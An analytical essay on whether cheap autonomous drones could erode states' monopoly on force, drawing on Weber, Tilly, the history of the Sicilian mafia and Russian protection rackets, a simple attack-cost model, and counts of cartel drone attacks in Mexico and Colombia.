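# Could cheap autonomous weapons erode the state's monopoly on coercion?

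## The state's monopoly on coercion and the claim that cheap weapons threaten it

A state's monopoly on coercion is its largely successful claim to decide who may use force in its territory. The idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, and most arguments about armed groups and weak governments still start from it. Since about 2012, several writers have warned that cheap weapons, especially small drones that find and strike targets by themselves, could undermine this monopoly. In the strongest version, private groups threaten anyone they like without being punished, and eventually tax and rule people as governments do.

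### A claim to authorise force

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined the state by the means it uses, because states have pursued too many different ends to be defined by them. He described a state as a community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a particular territory. Everyone else has a right to use force only as far as the state permits.

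The state can keep its monopoly on coercion while bouncers, security guards and a shopkeeper fighting off a robber use force, because the law allows them to. The monopoly weakens when people use force without legal authority and routinely get away with it.

That happens everywhere to some extent, and the word "successfully" in the definition allows for it. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the historical sociologist Charles Tilly describes officials who "more or less successfully" claim control over the main means of violence. Researchers therefore measure the monopoly by degree. Under Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Codebook for Country Assessments* (2024), country experts score 137 countries from 1 to 10 on each of 49 indicators, and a contested monopoly on force is one of several problems of "stateness". Our World in Data's *Stateness Index* (2026) reports the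 combined stateness score, which also covers public services, access to citizenship and the influence of religious dogma. A country's score can therefore fall without the state losing any control over force.

The gaps in the state's monopoly on coercion can be very large. *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing, Schouela and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2020 survey of 1,000 to 1,200 people in each of 18 countries. Fourteen percent of respondents said that local criminal groups improve security or impose order, which corresponds to some 77 to 101 million people. The question referred loosely to "your municipality or neighborhood", so some respondents may live near such a group without living under its rules. The researchers still think the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

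Criminal groups that govern territory seldom try to overthrow the state, and police can usually enter their areas. The researchers call this arrangement a "duopoly of violence". Among places with criminal groups, those where the groups govern tend to have more state institutions nearby. Large-scale private rule predates cheap drones and does not require the state to be absent, so any claim about what new weapons will do has to start from that baseline.

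### What can happen to a shopkeeper

Writers on this subject often treat a group's ability to kill people as an ability to rule them. To see the difference, suppose a local gang takes an interest in a woman who runs a hardware shop.

If a gunman shoots her, that is killing. It removes a person, and by itself it gets nobody to do anything.

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening harm. For example, a gang might coerce a woman into withdrawing her statement to the police by threatening to hurt her. The threat works only if she is alive to withdraw the statement and believes that the gang will hurt her if she refuses and will not if she complies.

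Extortion is taking payment under threat. For example, someone might message a shopkeeper demanding 200 a month and threatening to burn her shop if she refuses. She may get nothing in return except that her shop isn't burned.

The shopkeeper might want protection. In return for the 200 she pays, the gang shields her from harm by others, or from its own threats. If a second gang comes asking for money, the first sends it away, and if someone robs the till, the first gang gets the takings back.

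The gang goes further and governs the street when it forbids theft there, decides who may open a competing shop, and settles the shopkeeper's quarrel with a supplier over an unpaid bill. A non-state group that regularly collects payment, enforces rules and keeps rivals out of a place or market runs what can be called a private coercive order.

The distinction between extortion and governing matters most for the rest of the argument. Uribe and colleagues draw it as their co-author, the political scientist Benjamin Lessing, does. He defines criminal governance as imposing rules on behaviour and excludes "pure extortion, where the only rule is 'pay.'" Weber (1922), *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, sets the further condition that every true relation of authority includes "a certain minimum of voluntary submission", by which Weber meant some interest in obeying. A shopkeeper who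 dislikes the gang but thinks its rules keep thieves away has such an interest.

### Who produces the danger?

Protection and extortion can look identical to a shopkeeper, since in both cases a man collects money from her every month. Tilly distinguished them by whether the seller also produces the danger. Someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it is a racketeer. Someone who supplies a needed shield and has little control over whether the danger appears is a legitimate protector, especially if he charges no more than his competitors. A collector who is responsible for the fires on the shopkeeper's street is therefore a racketeer, but he may be a legitimate protector if a rival gang sets them.

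Tilly argued that governments sometimes invent or provoke foreign threats, and that their own repression and taxation are often the largest danger their citizens face. By this standard, many of them operate much as racketeers do. States came to look different from racketeers through war and taxation in early modern Europe. The test therefore cannot distinguish a state from a gang, because either can pass or fail it. It also works only if the shopkeeper knows who is setting the fires, and she would not know if the weapon were untraceable.

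### What the writers who expect erosion argue

Wittes and Blum (2015), in *The Future of Violence*, argued that governments which can no longer protect people from harm will lose their legitimacy. They think drones, computer networks and biotechnology all lead to a world of "many-to-many" threats, in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere. The liberal state rests on a bargain in which people give up some liberty to a government strong enough to protect them, and Wittes and Blum ask what becomes of that bargain if technology leaves the government "toothless".

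Blum's earlier essay, *Invisible Threats*, describes the mechanism in more detail. It focuses on how new weapons spread widely, work at a distance, and hide the attacker. Hiding the attacker matters most, because courts and armies both assume that someone can trace an attack to its source and hold the source responsible. When no one can, Blum wrote, human violence comes to resemble a natural disaster, and the only remedies are "preparedness, recovery, and prayer". Citizens who can't rely on the state would then buy private protection, or form networks to watch for offenders and punish them.

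Blum attached serious caveats to this argument. In the essay, Blum deliberately concentrates on attack, leaves out most possible defences, and concedes that earlier reports of the death of sovereignty were premature. At the book's launch in 2015, Blum said that the existence of the nation state was "in peril", according to CIMA's *All Cybersecurity All the Time, Part II*. But BRINK News' *Could New Technologies Unleash a New Wave of International Violence?* reports that Blum also allowed at the launch that states may turn out to be the biggest winners. The political theorist William Galston objected there that technology may also strengthen the defenders of order, perhaps after a delay. The book keeps the state as the main provider of security and calls for more surveillance, with checks on it.

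*Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (Nautilus, 2019) presents a starker version of the claim. Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, borrowed the word "omniviolence" from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. The argument centres on the ratio of killers to killed. As that ratio falls, a handful of people can do what once took an army. Torres reasoned from Thomas Hobbes, who held that the state earns obedience by acting as referee between its subjects. On this view, a state that can't stop anyone from attacking anyone else fails as referee, and a war of all against all follows. Torres ends the essay with some doubts, including that defence may stay ahead of attack.

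Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is more specific about which weapons matter in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*. He distinguishes remotely piloted drones, which a person steers, from autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human control once launched. Most of the armed drones that criminals use today are piloted. Russell argues that a small group can use only as many piloted drones as it has pilots, while autonomous weapons remove that limit. He therefore thinks small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons would change little, except that remote assassination would become more of a worry because the weapons need no communication link that defenders could trace. He thinks the main danger is large numbers of them, which he regards as weapons of mass destruction. His argument does not address who would collect money or give orders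 after an attack.

In *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, an essay in The New Atlantis, the political scientist Sims (2026) expects parts of the world to slip into "gray zones", where the state exists in name but no longer keeps order. Companies backed by great powers might fill the gap, much as the Hudson's Bay Company once raised militias and enforced laws in North America under British authority. So might "entrepreneurial warlords" with drones and local support. In such places, legitimacy would come from the ability to provide security. Sims thinks Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia have the means to adapt, and that the more likely outcome there is a harder state that watches its citizens closely.

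Sims's evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. The essay opens with two strikes from June 2025, Israel's on Iranian air defences and Ukraine's on Russian bombers, which show that small drones can get past a large state's defences. But states planned and carried out both strikes using state intelligence, so they are little evidence of what a gang or a warlord could do, and no evidence of whether people would obey one.

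### The claim in five steps

Put together, these writers supply most of a single argument, though none of them makes all of it.

1. Force becomes cheap. People with little money and no army gain the means to kill at a distance. All of the writers accept this step, and Russell adds that autonomy removes the need for pilots.
2. Threats go unpunished. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack well enough to punish or retaliate, fails often enough that attackers stop fearing it. This is Blum's main concern.
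3. Threats bring steady revenue. The shopkeeper pays this month and next month, and so do her neighbours. Blum, Sims and the Nautilus essay all pass over this step.
4. The group protects and rules. It keeps other predators away, enforces rules, and gets people to obey for reasons beyond immediate fear. Sims assumes that a group which masters violence will manage this.
5. The order survives the state's response. Police, soldiers, surveillance and new laws all fail to dislodge it, or the state decides not to try. Sims expects this in the gray zones only.

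The full conclusion requires all five steps. If each had a 70 percent chance, assuming the previous ones had happened, the whole chain would have only about a 17 percent chance (0.7^5). The numbers are made up, but a story can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. The first two steps alone, however, would be enough for a great many murders and for the heavily surveilled state that Sims and Torres both describe.

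### Four signs of erosion

Four signs of erosion are worth tracking to test the claim against evidence, each as a change from a baseline that is already high, at least in Latin America.

More private killing is the easiest to count: deaths and attacks by people acting without the state's permission.

Private taxation means regular payments, at a rate the group sets, from people who do not belong to it. A robbery doesn't count, however large. Reports of extortion may not reliably reveal this sign. In the Latin American survey, people who reported that a criminal group kept order were less likely to report that it extorted anyone, even in places where other evidence indicates that such groups collect taxes. Uribe and colleagues suggest that governing may make the payments seem legitimate. If so, complaints of extortion could fall as private taxation becomes established.

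Private rule-making is visible when residents follow a group's rules on theft, opening hours or debts and take their disputes to the group instead of a court.

The last sign is that officials obey private threats. A judge drops a case, or a police commander stops patrols on the shopkeeper's street, because a group demanded it. Tilly, drawing on the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, argues that an authority is legitimate to the extent that other authorities are likely to confirm its decisions. A mayor who carries out a gang's order confirms it in this sense, whatever the mayor thinks of the gang.

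Killing alone does not erode the state's monopoly on coercion, because it does not determine who makes decisions, who collects taxes or whom people obey. Blum cites an estimate of 90 guns for every 100 people in the United States, and 10,000 to 20,000 gun homicides a year. Americans have long had access to cheap lethal weapons, yet despite these deaths they still pay taxes to the government and sue each other in its courts.

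Homicides can also fall partly because a criminal group governs an area, so a lower count does not show that the state has gained control. São Paulo was once Brazil's murder capital and became one of its safest cities. Uribe and colleagues report that this was partly due to the Primeiro Comando da Capital, a criminal organisation that governs many of the city's residents.

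## What a mafia sells and why mafias arose where they did

A mafia is a criminal group that mainly sells protection and settles disputes, though it may also trade illegal goods. Sicily's is the oldest and the most studied. Its members used their capacity for violence to gain regular income and later influence over farming, trade and elections. People who think cheap weapons will erode the state's monopoly on coercion expect other armed groups to do roughly the same. Cheaper weapons should produce more mafias if the first mafiosi were short of the means of violence, but may not if they were short of something else.

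### Protection as a business

In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta treated the mafia as an industry that produces and sells private protection. His best-known example is the sale of an animal. The breeder and the butcher each expect the other to cheat, and neither trusts the courts to put things right, so both pay a third man a percentage to guarantee the deal. The threat of what he would do to a cheat keeps both sides honest, and if all goes well he does nothing.

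A man who sells guarantees needs information, because he can't punish a thief or a defaulter without knowing who it is. He needs secrecy, because he breaks the law himself and knows things about his clients that would interest the police. He must be able to use violence against people who may have armed friends. He also needs a reputation for punishing cheats, because customers can't try out a guarantee before buying it. That reputation deters cheating, so he rarely has to punish anyone.

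Selling protection could involve little work. A former estate manager quoted in Bandiera (2002), *Land Reform, the Market for Protection*, said that cattle theft stopped when the estate put a mafioso on a yearly salary. The man rarely inspected the farm but "let it be known that he kept watch" over it. According to a writer from 1900, also quoted by Bandiera, such careers began when people believed a field guard had committed a murder or two, which set him up for life and raised his pay.

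### Protection or extortion?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued instead, in *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?*, that the core business of organised crime is extortion, a kind of tax on people such as illegal bookmakers. A bookmaker is an ideal victim because he has steady takings, can't go to the police, and can't hide from a gang, since his customers have to be able to find him. The gang wants to be the only one taxing him, because a bookmaker who has paid one gang has less left for the next.

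Peter Reuter, another economist, studied bookmaking, illegal lotteries and loan-sharking in New York. In *Disorganized Crime* (1983) he described many small, short-lived operators and little sign that the Mafia controlled them. But the Mafia's reputation for violence let its members charge criminals for settling their disputes and demand money from some of them with little risk of refusal.

These accounts differ on what would happen if the group disappeared. A bookmaker who pays only to be left alone would be better off, but the butcher and the breeder would have to find another guarantor or stop trading with each other. Customers like these have a reason to keep a mafia going, which is the interest in obeying that Weber thought every true relation of authority includes.

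Sicily had customers of both kinds. Bandiera notes that by 1876 the mafia was enforcing a cartel among millers near Palermo. Every miller gained from the agreed price but was tempted to undercut it, and no court would have enforced the deal. The mafia protected the millers from one another's cheating, a service they wanted and couldn't get from the state. But a farmer in the province of Trapani complained that mafiosi stole the draught animals or burned the harvest of anyone who refused to pay.

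Bandiera reconciles the two by arguing that mafiosi first gained power and standing by working for the upper classes, then used these to extort money from other people. That sequence is plausible, though it must have varied from place to place. It means that later extortion is weak evidence of how a group started.

### Sicily after feudalism

Until 1812, barons owned most of Sicily's land and kept private armies to guard it. Parliament then abolished feudalism, and over the next half-century land reforms, seizures for debt and sales of Church property broke up many estates. Bandiera cites an estimate that the number of large landowners rose from 2,000 to 20,000 between 1812 and 1860.

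The new owners mostly lived in cities, as the barons had, and the farm workers lived in towns, so almost nobody was on the land at night. Peasants were getting poorer, and many turned to banditry. The government usually had fewer than 350 rural policemen for the whole island. It recruited most of them from former bandits because they knew the local criminals, but they often colluded with them. The new Italian state, which took over in 1860–61, did little better.

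So a great many people now owned property that the state wouldn't protect, and the barons' former guards were free to work for anyone who paid. Gambetta thought both conditions mattered. Economists have since tried to find out why the mafia appeared in some towns and not others, and most have looked at who needed protection.

### Two landowners and one band of thieves

Bandiera's explanation starts from the fact that a guard sends thieves elsewhere. Suppose Carlo and Rosa own neighbouring estates, and each year bandits rob one of them and take 40. Without guards, each is equally likely to be robbed, so each loses 20 a year on average.

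Carlo now hires a mafioso for 15, so the bandits go to Rosa's estate every time. Carlo's costs fall from 20 to 15, and Rosa's rise from 20 to 40. Rosa then hires the mafioso too. With both estates guarded, the bandits choose at random again, and each owner loses 20 to theft and pays 15 for protection. An owner who stopped paying would lose 40 instead of 35. Both would be better off if neither had ever paid, but each is better off paying whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

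The mafioso in this example has neither prevented nor caused any thefts. He earns money by shifting the danger of theft from some people to others, so he doesn't fit Tilly's distinction between a racketeer and a legitimate protector very well.

In Bandiera's formal model, the mafia can protect a fixed share of all the income from the land, and landowners make offers that depend on who else gets protected. Suppose two landowners, Carlo and Rosa, each earn 500, and the mafia can protect 800 of the total 1,000. If it protects only Carlo, he keeps all 500. If it protects both, each keeps 400. Carlo would therefore pay 100 to have Rosa left unprotected, so Rosa has to pay 100 to be protected. Carlo has to pay the same for the same reason, and the mafia collects 200.

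More owners means more people who would pay to keep any one neighbour out. Theft takes 200 in every row of this table, which works the model through for the same land:

| Number of owners | Each owner pays | Mafia collects | Owners keep, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| 3 | 133 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 150 | 600 | 200 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 800 | 0 |

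In general, with n owners, total income Y and a protected share p, the mafia collects (n − 1)(1 − p)Y. This amount rises with the number of owners until it reaches pY, then stays there. A single owner pays nothing because he has no neighbour to outbid and, in the model, protection costs nothing to supply.

If the mafia can choose how much to protect, it does best with n owners by protecting (n − 1)/n of their income, which is half with two owners and 90 percent with ten. It never protects everything, because some theft keeps its customers frightened, and Bandiera notes that the mafia might even commission thefts itself.

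Bandiera's argument that landowners as a class lost out needs the extra assumption that bandits would have taken much less when nobody had a guard, as in the first example. In the formal model, bandits take everything from an unguarded owner, so Carlo and Rosa, who each end up with 300 after paying, do much better than they would with no mafia. Bandiera allows for the case of smaller losses in a footnote. Whether it describes Sicily depends on how bad banditry would have been without mafiosi, which nobody knows.

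### Land, lemons and sulphur

To test the model, Bandiera used an 1880s parliamentary inquiry covering 70 places in western Sicily. Prosecutors had described the local mafia, which Bandiera scored from 0 (none) to 3 (very strong), and mayors had reported whether small, medium or large landholdings prevailed. Mafia activity scored 2 or 3 in 28 of the 55 places with small or medium holdings, but in only 3 of the 15 dominated by large estates. On average, the score was about 0.7 points higher where land was divided.

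That fits the theory, but the support is weak. Land division alone accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the scores, and Bandiera had no local figures for banditry, policing or absent landlords. Buonanno, Durante and colleagues (2011) also question the result in *On the Historical and Geographic Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, because divided land tends to go with dense population and rugged terrain, either of which could attract a mafia for other reasons.

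The lemon trade may also explain why the mafia arose in Sicily. Demand soared after the British navy adopted lemon juice against scurvy, and Sicily became a leading supplier. A lemon grove takes years to bear fruit and needs watering every week, and a thief can pick hundreds of lemons in a night. Growers usually sold through brokers, sometimes before the fruit was ripe, so they also had to worry about broken deals. Mafiosi guarded the groves and guaranteed the deals. A lemon placed on the gate showed that the crop was sold and that the mafia protected it.

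In the 1880s inquiry, judges in 51 of 143 towns and districts across the island named the mafia as the main form of local crime. Places where citrus was a leading crop were about 20 percentage points more likely to be among them, after allowing for other crops and landownership. That comparison could mislead if, for example, mafiosi influenced what people planted. But they couldn't influence frost, which kills lemon blossom within minutes. An estimate that uses only the differences in citrus growing predicted by the length of the frost-free season puts the effect at about 54 points. According to *Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2020), researchers who favour the citrus explanation stress both how easily an enemy could vandalise a grove or cut off its water and how much money it made.

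Sulphur was the island's other great export. Sicily produced as much as 83 percent of the world's supply in the 1890s, and most of the deposits lay near the surface, within easy reach. The mines had almost no law. Owners paid miners once a week, and each day's digging was worth two or three days' wages, so every miner had to guard his own heap. In 1883 police uncovered a mafia-type brotherhood in the mining town of Favara. Courts convicted 107 of its members, 72 of whom worked in the sulphur industry.

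Buonanno, Durante and colleagues (2015), in *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines*, found that municipalities with more sulphur mines had more mafia. They studied 285 municipalities, using a map of mafia strength that the police officer Antonino Cutrera drew in 1900, and controlled for crops, terrain, roads, ports and population. They compared municipalities only within the same administrative department, of which there were 24, because the state organised courts and policing by department. The effect is steady but modest, with about 30 extra mines corresponding to one step up the four-point scale of mafia strength. Sulphur had made no difference to population growth before 1800, which suggests that the mining towns weren't already unusual before the boom.

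The same study found no effect of divided land and no positive effect of good citrus land. According to the study, several earlier researchers misread the 1880s inquiry, because the magistrates who described the mafia were answering for whole districts, not single towns. Yet tests on Cutrera's map, the source that Buonanno and colleagues prefer, also show a positive citrus effect. The disagreement may come from the controls. Lemons grew in a few coastal areas, so comparisons within departments have less variation in citrus land.

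I wouldn't rely on any of these studies to identify the single cause of the mafia, and the sulphur researchers don't claim to have found it. The crops and minerals were all valuable and easy to steal, and their owners couldn't rely on the police or courts. These shared conditions matter more here than the particular goods. They don't settle the argument between Gambetta and Schelling, because a lemon grower with no police to call has reason to buy real protection and is also vulnerable to extortion.

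### Landowners who bought violence

Some customers wanted violence itself. In the early 1890s Sicilian peasants and workers formed leagues, the Fasci, which became Italy's first mass socialist movement. They demanded better pay, longer leases and lower local taxes. A severe drought in the spring of 1893 roughly halved that year's harvest, and the leagues spread quickly. The government in Rome hesitated to suppress them, and Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca argue that landowners, estate managers and local politicians turned to mafiosi instead. At Giardinello, near Palermo, gunmen in the mayor's house shot five peasants dead as a demonstration was breaking up.

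Mafiosi also stopped leagues from forming, so comparing towns with and without leagues would give a misleading estimate of the leagues' effect on the mafia. The economists instead used differences in rainfall, which neither side controlled. Across 245 municipalities, a town with very low rainfall that spring was about 35 percentage points more likely to have a peasant league than a town with plenty of rain. Where the drought led peasants to form a league, the mafia's score on Cutrera's map was about 1.5 points higher by 1900. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the fight against the leagues may explain as much as 38 percent of the mafia's strength that year.

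The size of that effect is uncertain. Once the study includes all its controls, rainfall predicts the leagues only weakly, and estimates built on a weak predictor can be far off. The direction is easier to believe, since dry springs in other years had no similar effect. The study explains the mafia's spread rather than its origin, since the mafia already existed around Palermo and in some mining towns by then.

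### The police as organisers

In the market explanations, the mafia fills a gap that the state left. Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a school of historians who emphasise how governments and local politicians used criminal groups against their opponents, which would mean that the state helped to create the mafia.

There is good evidence that the authorities in Palermo used the mafia to keep order. After a revolt in 1866, the city's police chief, Giuseppe Albanese, told a commission of inquiry that the previous regime had been right to use mafia leaders for this purpose, and he used them himself. The chief prosecutor, Diego Tajani, found that the police employed men with criminal records and went easy on crimes by their informers. Some evidence suggested that Albanese had arranged for mafiosi to murder criminals he considered dangerous. The authorities issued a warrant for Albanese's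 arrest, but Tajani ended up resigning. In nearby Monreale, contemporaries believed that the police chief's brother had organised a "new" mafia to fight an older one that had slipped out of control. Tajani told parliament in 1875 that the mafia was dangerous "because it is an instrument of local government".

If this is right, Gambetta's list of inputs leaves out official tolerance. A protector whom the police leave alone can offer far more than an equally well-armed rival whom they are hunting.

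This history also casts doubt on the statistics. Officials used the word "mafioso" loosely, and sometimes to attack their opponents. In 1877 the interior minister told parliament that socialists in Sicily were mafiosi. Every score in the studies above comes from the judgement of a prosecutor, a magistrate or a policeman. Some towns, especially those with peasant leagues, may have scored high because the authorities disliked many of the people who lived there. The shootings show that mafiosi did attack the leagues, so bias can't fully explain the high scores, but it could have inflated them.

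### Russia in the 1990s

Russia is a second case, a century later. The Soviet state had owned nearly everything. Within a few years of its collapse, millions of people owned shops, flats and firms, and the courts and police could do little to protect these owners. A supplier who didn't get paid might win in court and still never collect the money.

In his article *Is Sicily the Future of Russia?* (1994), the sociologist Federico Varese argued that property in Russia had spread faster than the state's ability to protect it, as it had in Sicily after 1812, and that this created a demand for private protection. Former KGB officers and unemployed soldiers were available to meet it. Russians called such a protector a *krysha*, or roof.

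*Violent Entrepreneurs* (2002), by another sociologist, Vadim Volkov, describes how the roofs worked. Many early racketeers were former athletes, such as wrestlers and boxers, who began by demanding money from market traders and small firms. Some later collected debts, vetted business partners and negotiated when a deal went wrong. Before signing a contract, two firms would each find out who the other's roof was, and the roofs could then settle any dispute between themselves. In 1992 the state legalised private security companies, which let former police and KGB officers sell similar services openly.

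Customers seem to have seen some value in protection. Bandiera cites a survey of 203 small shopkeepers in three Russian cities, who regarded protection rackets as a substitute for ineffective police. But a shopkeeper could believe this and still pay mostly to avoid a beating, and the survey can't show how many would have bought protection if they had been free to refuse.

### What was scarce?

In both countries, people willing and able to use violence were easy to find. Buonanno and colleagues write that specialists in violence were "abundant throughout Sicily", and that a protector's key assets were information and reputation. Bandits also had guns and knives, and one magistrate complained in 1874 that country people feared these weapons more than the law. But if bandits who had robbed an estate promised its owner a year of safety, he had no reason to believe them.

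There is similar evidence from Japan. Bandiera reports research by the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Mark West, who followed the yakuza, Japan's mafia groups, over twenty-five years. Yakuza membership was higher when people filed fewer civil cases in the district courts, which suggests that the yakuza and the courts were competing to provide the same service. Something else that changed over the period, such as the economy, could also explain the pattern.

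So people appear to have lacked enforcement they could trust, for both property and deals. Cheap weapons don't directly provide that. They might help a group punish cheats, but they don't identify who cheated, and a weapon that nobody can trace may make it harder for the group to build a reputation.

The supply of violent men still mattered. One reason to think so is that protection markets grew in Sicily, Japan and Russia just after many trained men had lost their employers. These men were feudal guards in Sicily, samurai in Japan, and soldiers and security officers in Russia.

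In the inquiry into Sicilian towns, places where mayors said the land reforms had worked were more likely to have a mafia, but places where the land was actually more divided were not. If Bandiera's competition among landowners fully explained where mafias arose, the actual division of land should have predicted them and the mayors' reports should not have. One explanation is that breaking up feudal estates mattered mostly because it left the barons' guards free to sell their services to anyone.

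The third is that the mafia was mostly confined to the western half of the island for its first century. Gambetta's explanation, as Buonanno and colleagues summarise it in their earlier paper, is that landlords in the east lived closer to their land and were less divided among themselves, so they kept control of the men who did their fighting. If he is right, the two halves differed in whether violent men were free to work for themselves, not in how many there were.

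The statistical studies can't rule out a large role for supply. They compare towns on an island where armed men were available almost everywhere, so they can only measure the effects of things that varied from town to town, such as mines and lemons. They don't show what would happen if violence suddenly became cheap in a place where it had been expensive.

Leopoldo Franchetti, who investigated Sicily in 1876, wrote that the end of feudalism had made tyranny, like wealth, available to more people, and that anyone who wanted the services of violent men now had to deal with them as equals. Weapons that let a few people coerce others without a baron or an army could have a similar effect. But the men Franchetti described already knew every family in the district and who had stolen from whom, and their neighbours knew what they were capable of.

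## What autonomous weapons make cheaper

A criminal group pays for an act of violence in three ways. It buys equipment, it pays people to plan and carry out the attack, and it runs a risk of getting caught. The price of that risk is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the group would then lose, such as members in prison, seized money and police attention to its other business:

expected cost = equipment + people + (chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught)

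Most forecasts that cheap weapons will erode the state's monopoly on coercion start from the price of equipment. Guns were never scarce in Sicily or Russia, so it matters how much a group saves when only the weapon gets cheaper.

### The price of one attack

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gang spends 1,000 on a gun and 20,000 on a gunman and the people who help him. The police have a 10 percent chance of tracing the killing to the gang, which would cost it 300,000, so the risk costs it 30,000 on average. The attack therefore costs 51,000 in total. If guns were free, it would cost 50,000, a saving of about 2 percent.

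The gang would gain much more from anything that cut its spending on people or its risk:

| | Equipment | People | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired gunman | 1,000 | 20,000 | 10% × 300,000 = 30,000 | 51,000 |
| Hired gunman, free gun | 0 | 20,000 | 10% × 300,000 = 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Piloted drone, skilled crew | 5,000 | 35,000 | 5% × 300,000 = 15,000 | 55,000 |
| Autonomous weapon, small crew | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5% × 300,000 = 15,000 | 30,000 |

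In this example a drone halves the risk because nobody has to stand near the victim, but its skilled crew costs more than a gunman. The autonomous weapon is cheapest overall, even though the weapon itself costs five times as much as the gun. Different numbers would change the ranking, and nobody has good figures for the real costs. But as long as people and risk account for most of the total cost, the price of the weapon hardly affects it.

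The costs also depend on each other. Gunmen charge more for dangerous work, so a weapon that keeps its operator out of danger may also lower the operator's fee.

Russell points out that autonomy removes the need for pilots. This saves the most money in repeated attacks, because software costs about the same for one strike as for a thousand. If, for example, pilots cost 2,000 a strike and a group could replace them by spending an extra 200,000 at the start, autonomy would pay for itself after 100 strikes. That might make it worthwhile for an army or a cartel at war, but not for a gang that wants to kill one rival.

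An extortion gang needs to carry out few attacks if its victims believe its threats. If the gang collects 200 a month from the hardware shop and 49 others, it takes in 120,000 a year. If it has to carry out one attack a year to be believed, free guns would raise its annual profit from 69,000 to 70,000. In Gambetta's account, a successful protector rarely has to punish anyone, so free guns would save him even less.

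### What Mexico and Colombia have counted

During a traffic stop in October 2017, Mexican authorities found a commercial drone carrying a home-made bomb, one of the country's first documented armed drones. *Illicit Innovation*, a 2025 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Mexico's defence ministry counted 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. In September 2023, La Voz de Michoacán's *Aumentan ataques con drones equipados con explosivos; Michoacán es un foco rojo* reported the same total of 605 from the ministry's records.

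Later Mexican figures measure other things. Ministry records show 16 attacks on army personnel with drones and home-made explosives in 2025, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Mexico Logs 16 Armed-Drone Strikes on Army Across Five States*. That count leaves out attacks on police, rival gangs and villagers. Vanguardia's *Incautan a crimen organizado 221% más explosivos en 2026* (2026) reports that the military seized 706 explosive devices a month in the first eight months of 2026, against 220 a month in 2024. But groups also use explosives in road and car bombs, and seizures can rise because soldiers search harder. In October 2026 the defence secretary, Ricardo Trevilla Trejo, said drone attacks had fallen. Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones* notes that he gave neither figures nor a period.

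Researchers outside the government find far fewer attacks. NCITE (2026), a centre for research on terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, counted 221 armed-drone incidents by Mexican criminal groups from 2021 to 2025, using public information. The ministry had counted 600 in the first half of that period. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026), which summarises the report, attributes 6 incidents in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 2 in 2025 to one group, La Nueva Familia Michoacana. Fifteen of the 20 took place within 72 hours in March 2024, and with totals this small, a few days of attacks can look like a trend.

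Colombian groups began using armed drones later, and their attacks then multiplied faster. The country's military reported intercepting two armed drones in 2019, according to *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a review by the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS). The first lethal attack that Colombia reported killed a ten-year-old boy in July 2024. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two sets of figures for the years around that attack, one from the defence ministry and one from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), which monitors political violence worldwide.

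| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, defence ministry | 5 | 107 | 233 | 260 (half-year) | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |
| Colombia, defence ministry | – | – | – | 0 | 61 | 333 |
| Colombia, ACLED | – | – | – | 1 | 38 | 149 |

The Colombian ministry's figure for 2025 is more than twice ACLED's, even though UNMAS describes it as covering only "effective" attacks on the security forces. There is some reason to treat the ministry's figure with caution, since the defence minister presented it to the Senate in January 2026 while defending an emergency decree. But ACLED had no stake in the decree, and its count nearly quadrupled from 2024 to 2025, while the number of municipalities where it recorded attacks rose from 12 to 41. I'd trust the upward trend much more than either total.

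Some of the best-known Colombian evidence is doubtful. UNMAS attributes a rise in military casualties, from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025, to drones carrying explosives. But the ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, so those casualties must have had other causes too. In August 2025, a police helicopter came down during an anti-drug operation, killing 13 officers. Several accounts blame a drone, but UNMAS reports that mines around an improvised landing site could equally have been the cause.

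### Latin America in August and September 2026

ACLED had recorded about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America from 2018 to 21 August 2026, more than 72 percent of them since the start of 2025 (Amaya, *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*, CNN, September 2026). Of the 182 municipalities affected, 97 were in Colombia, mostly rural places near coca fields or trafficking routes.

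The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026) cites ACLED for the claim that armed groups now carry out more drone attacks in Colombia than anywhere else in the region, including Mexico. That may well be true today, but the ranking depends on whose count is used. ACLED's 670 events for the whole region over eight years barely exceed the 605 that Mexico's ministry had counted in its own country by mid-2023. Mexico's ministry also recorded events at a faster rate in early 2023 than Colombia's ministry did in 2025.

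In Brazil, gangs first used drones to smuggle goods into prisons, and some now use them to drop explosives. During a raid by about 2,500 officers on two groups of favelas in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025, footage showed a bomb falling towards the security forces. In Mexico, analysts see most of the drone activity in Sinaloa, where factions of one cartel are fighting each other, and in Michoacán.

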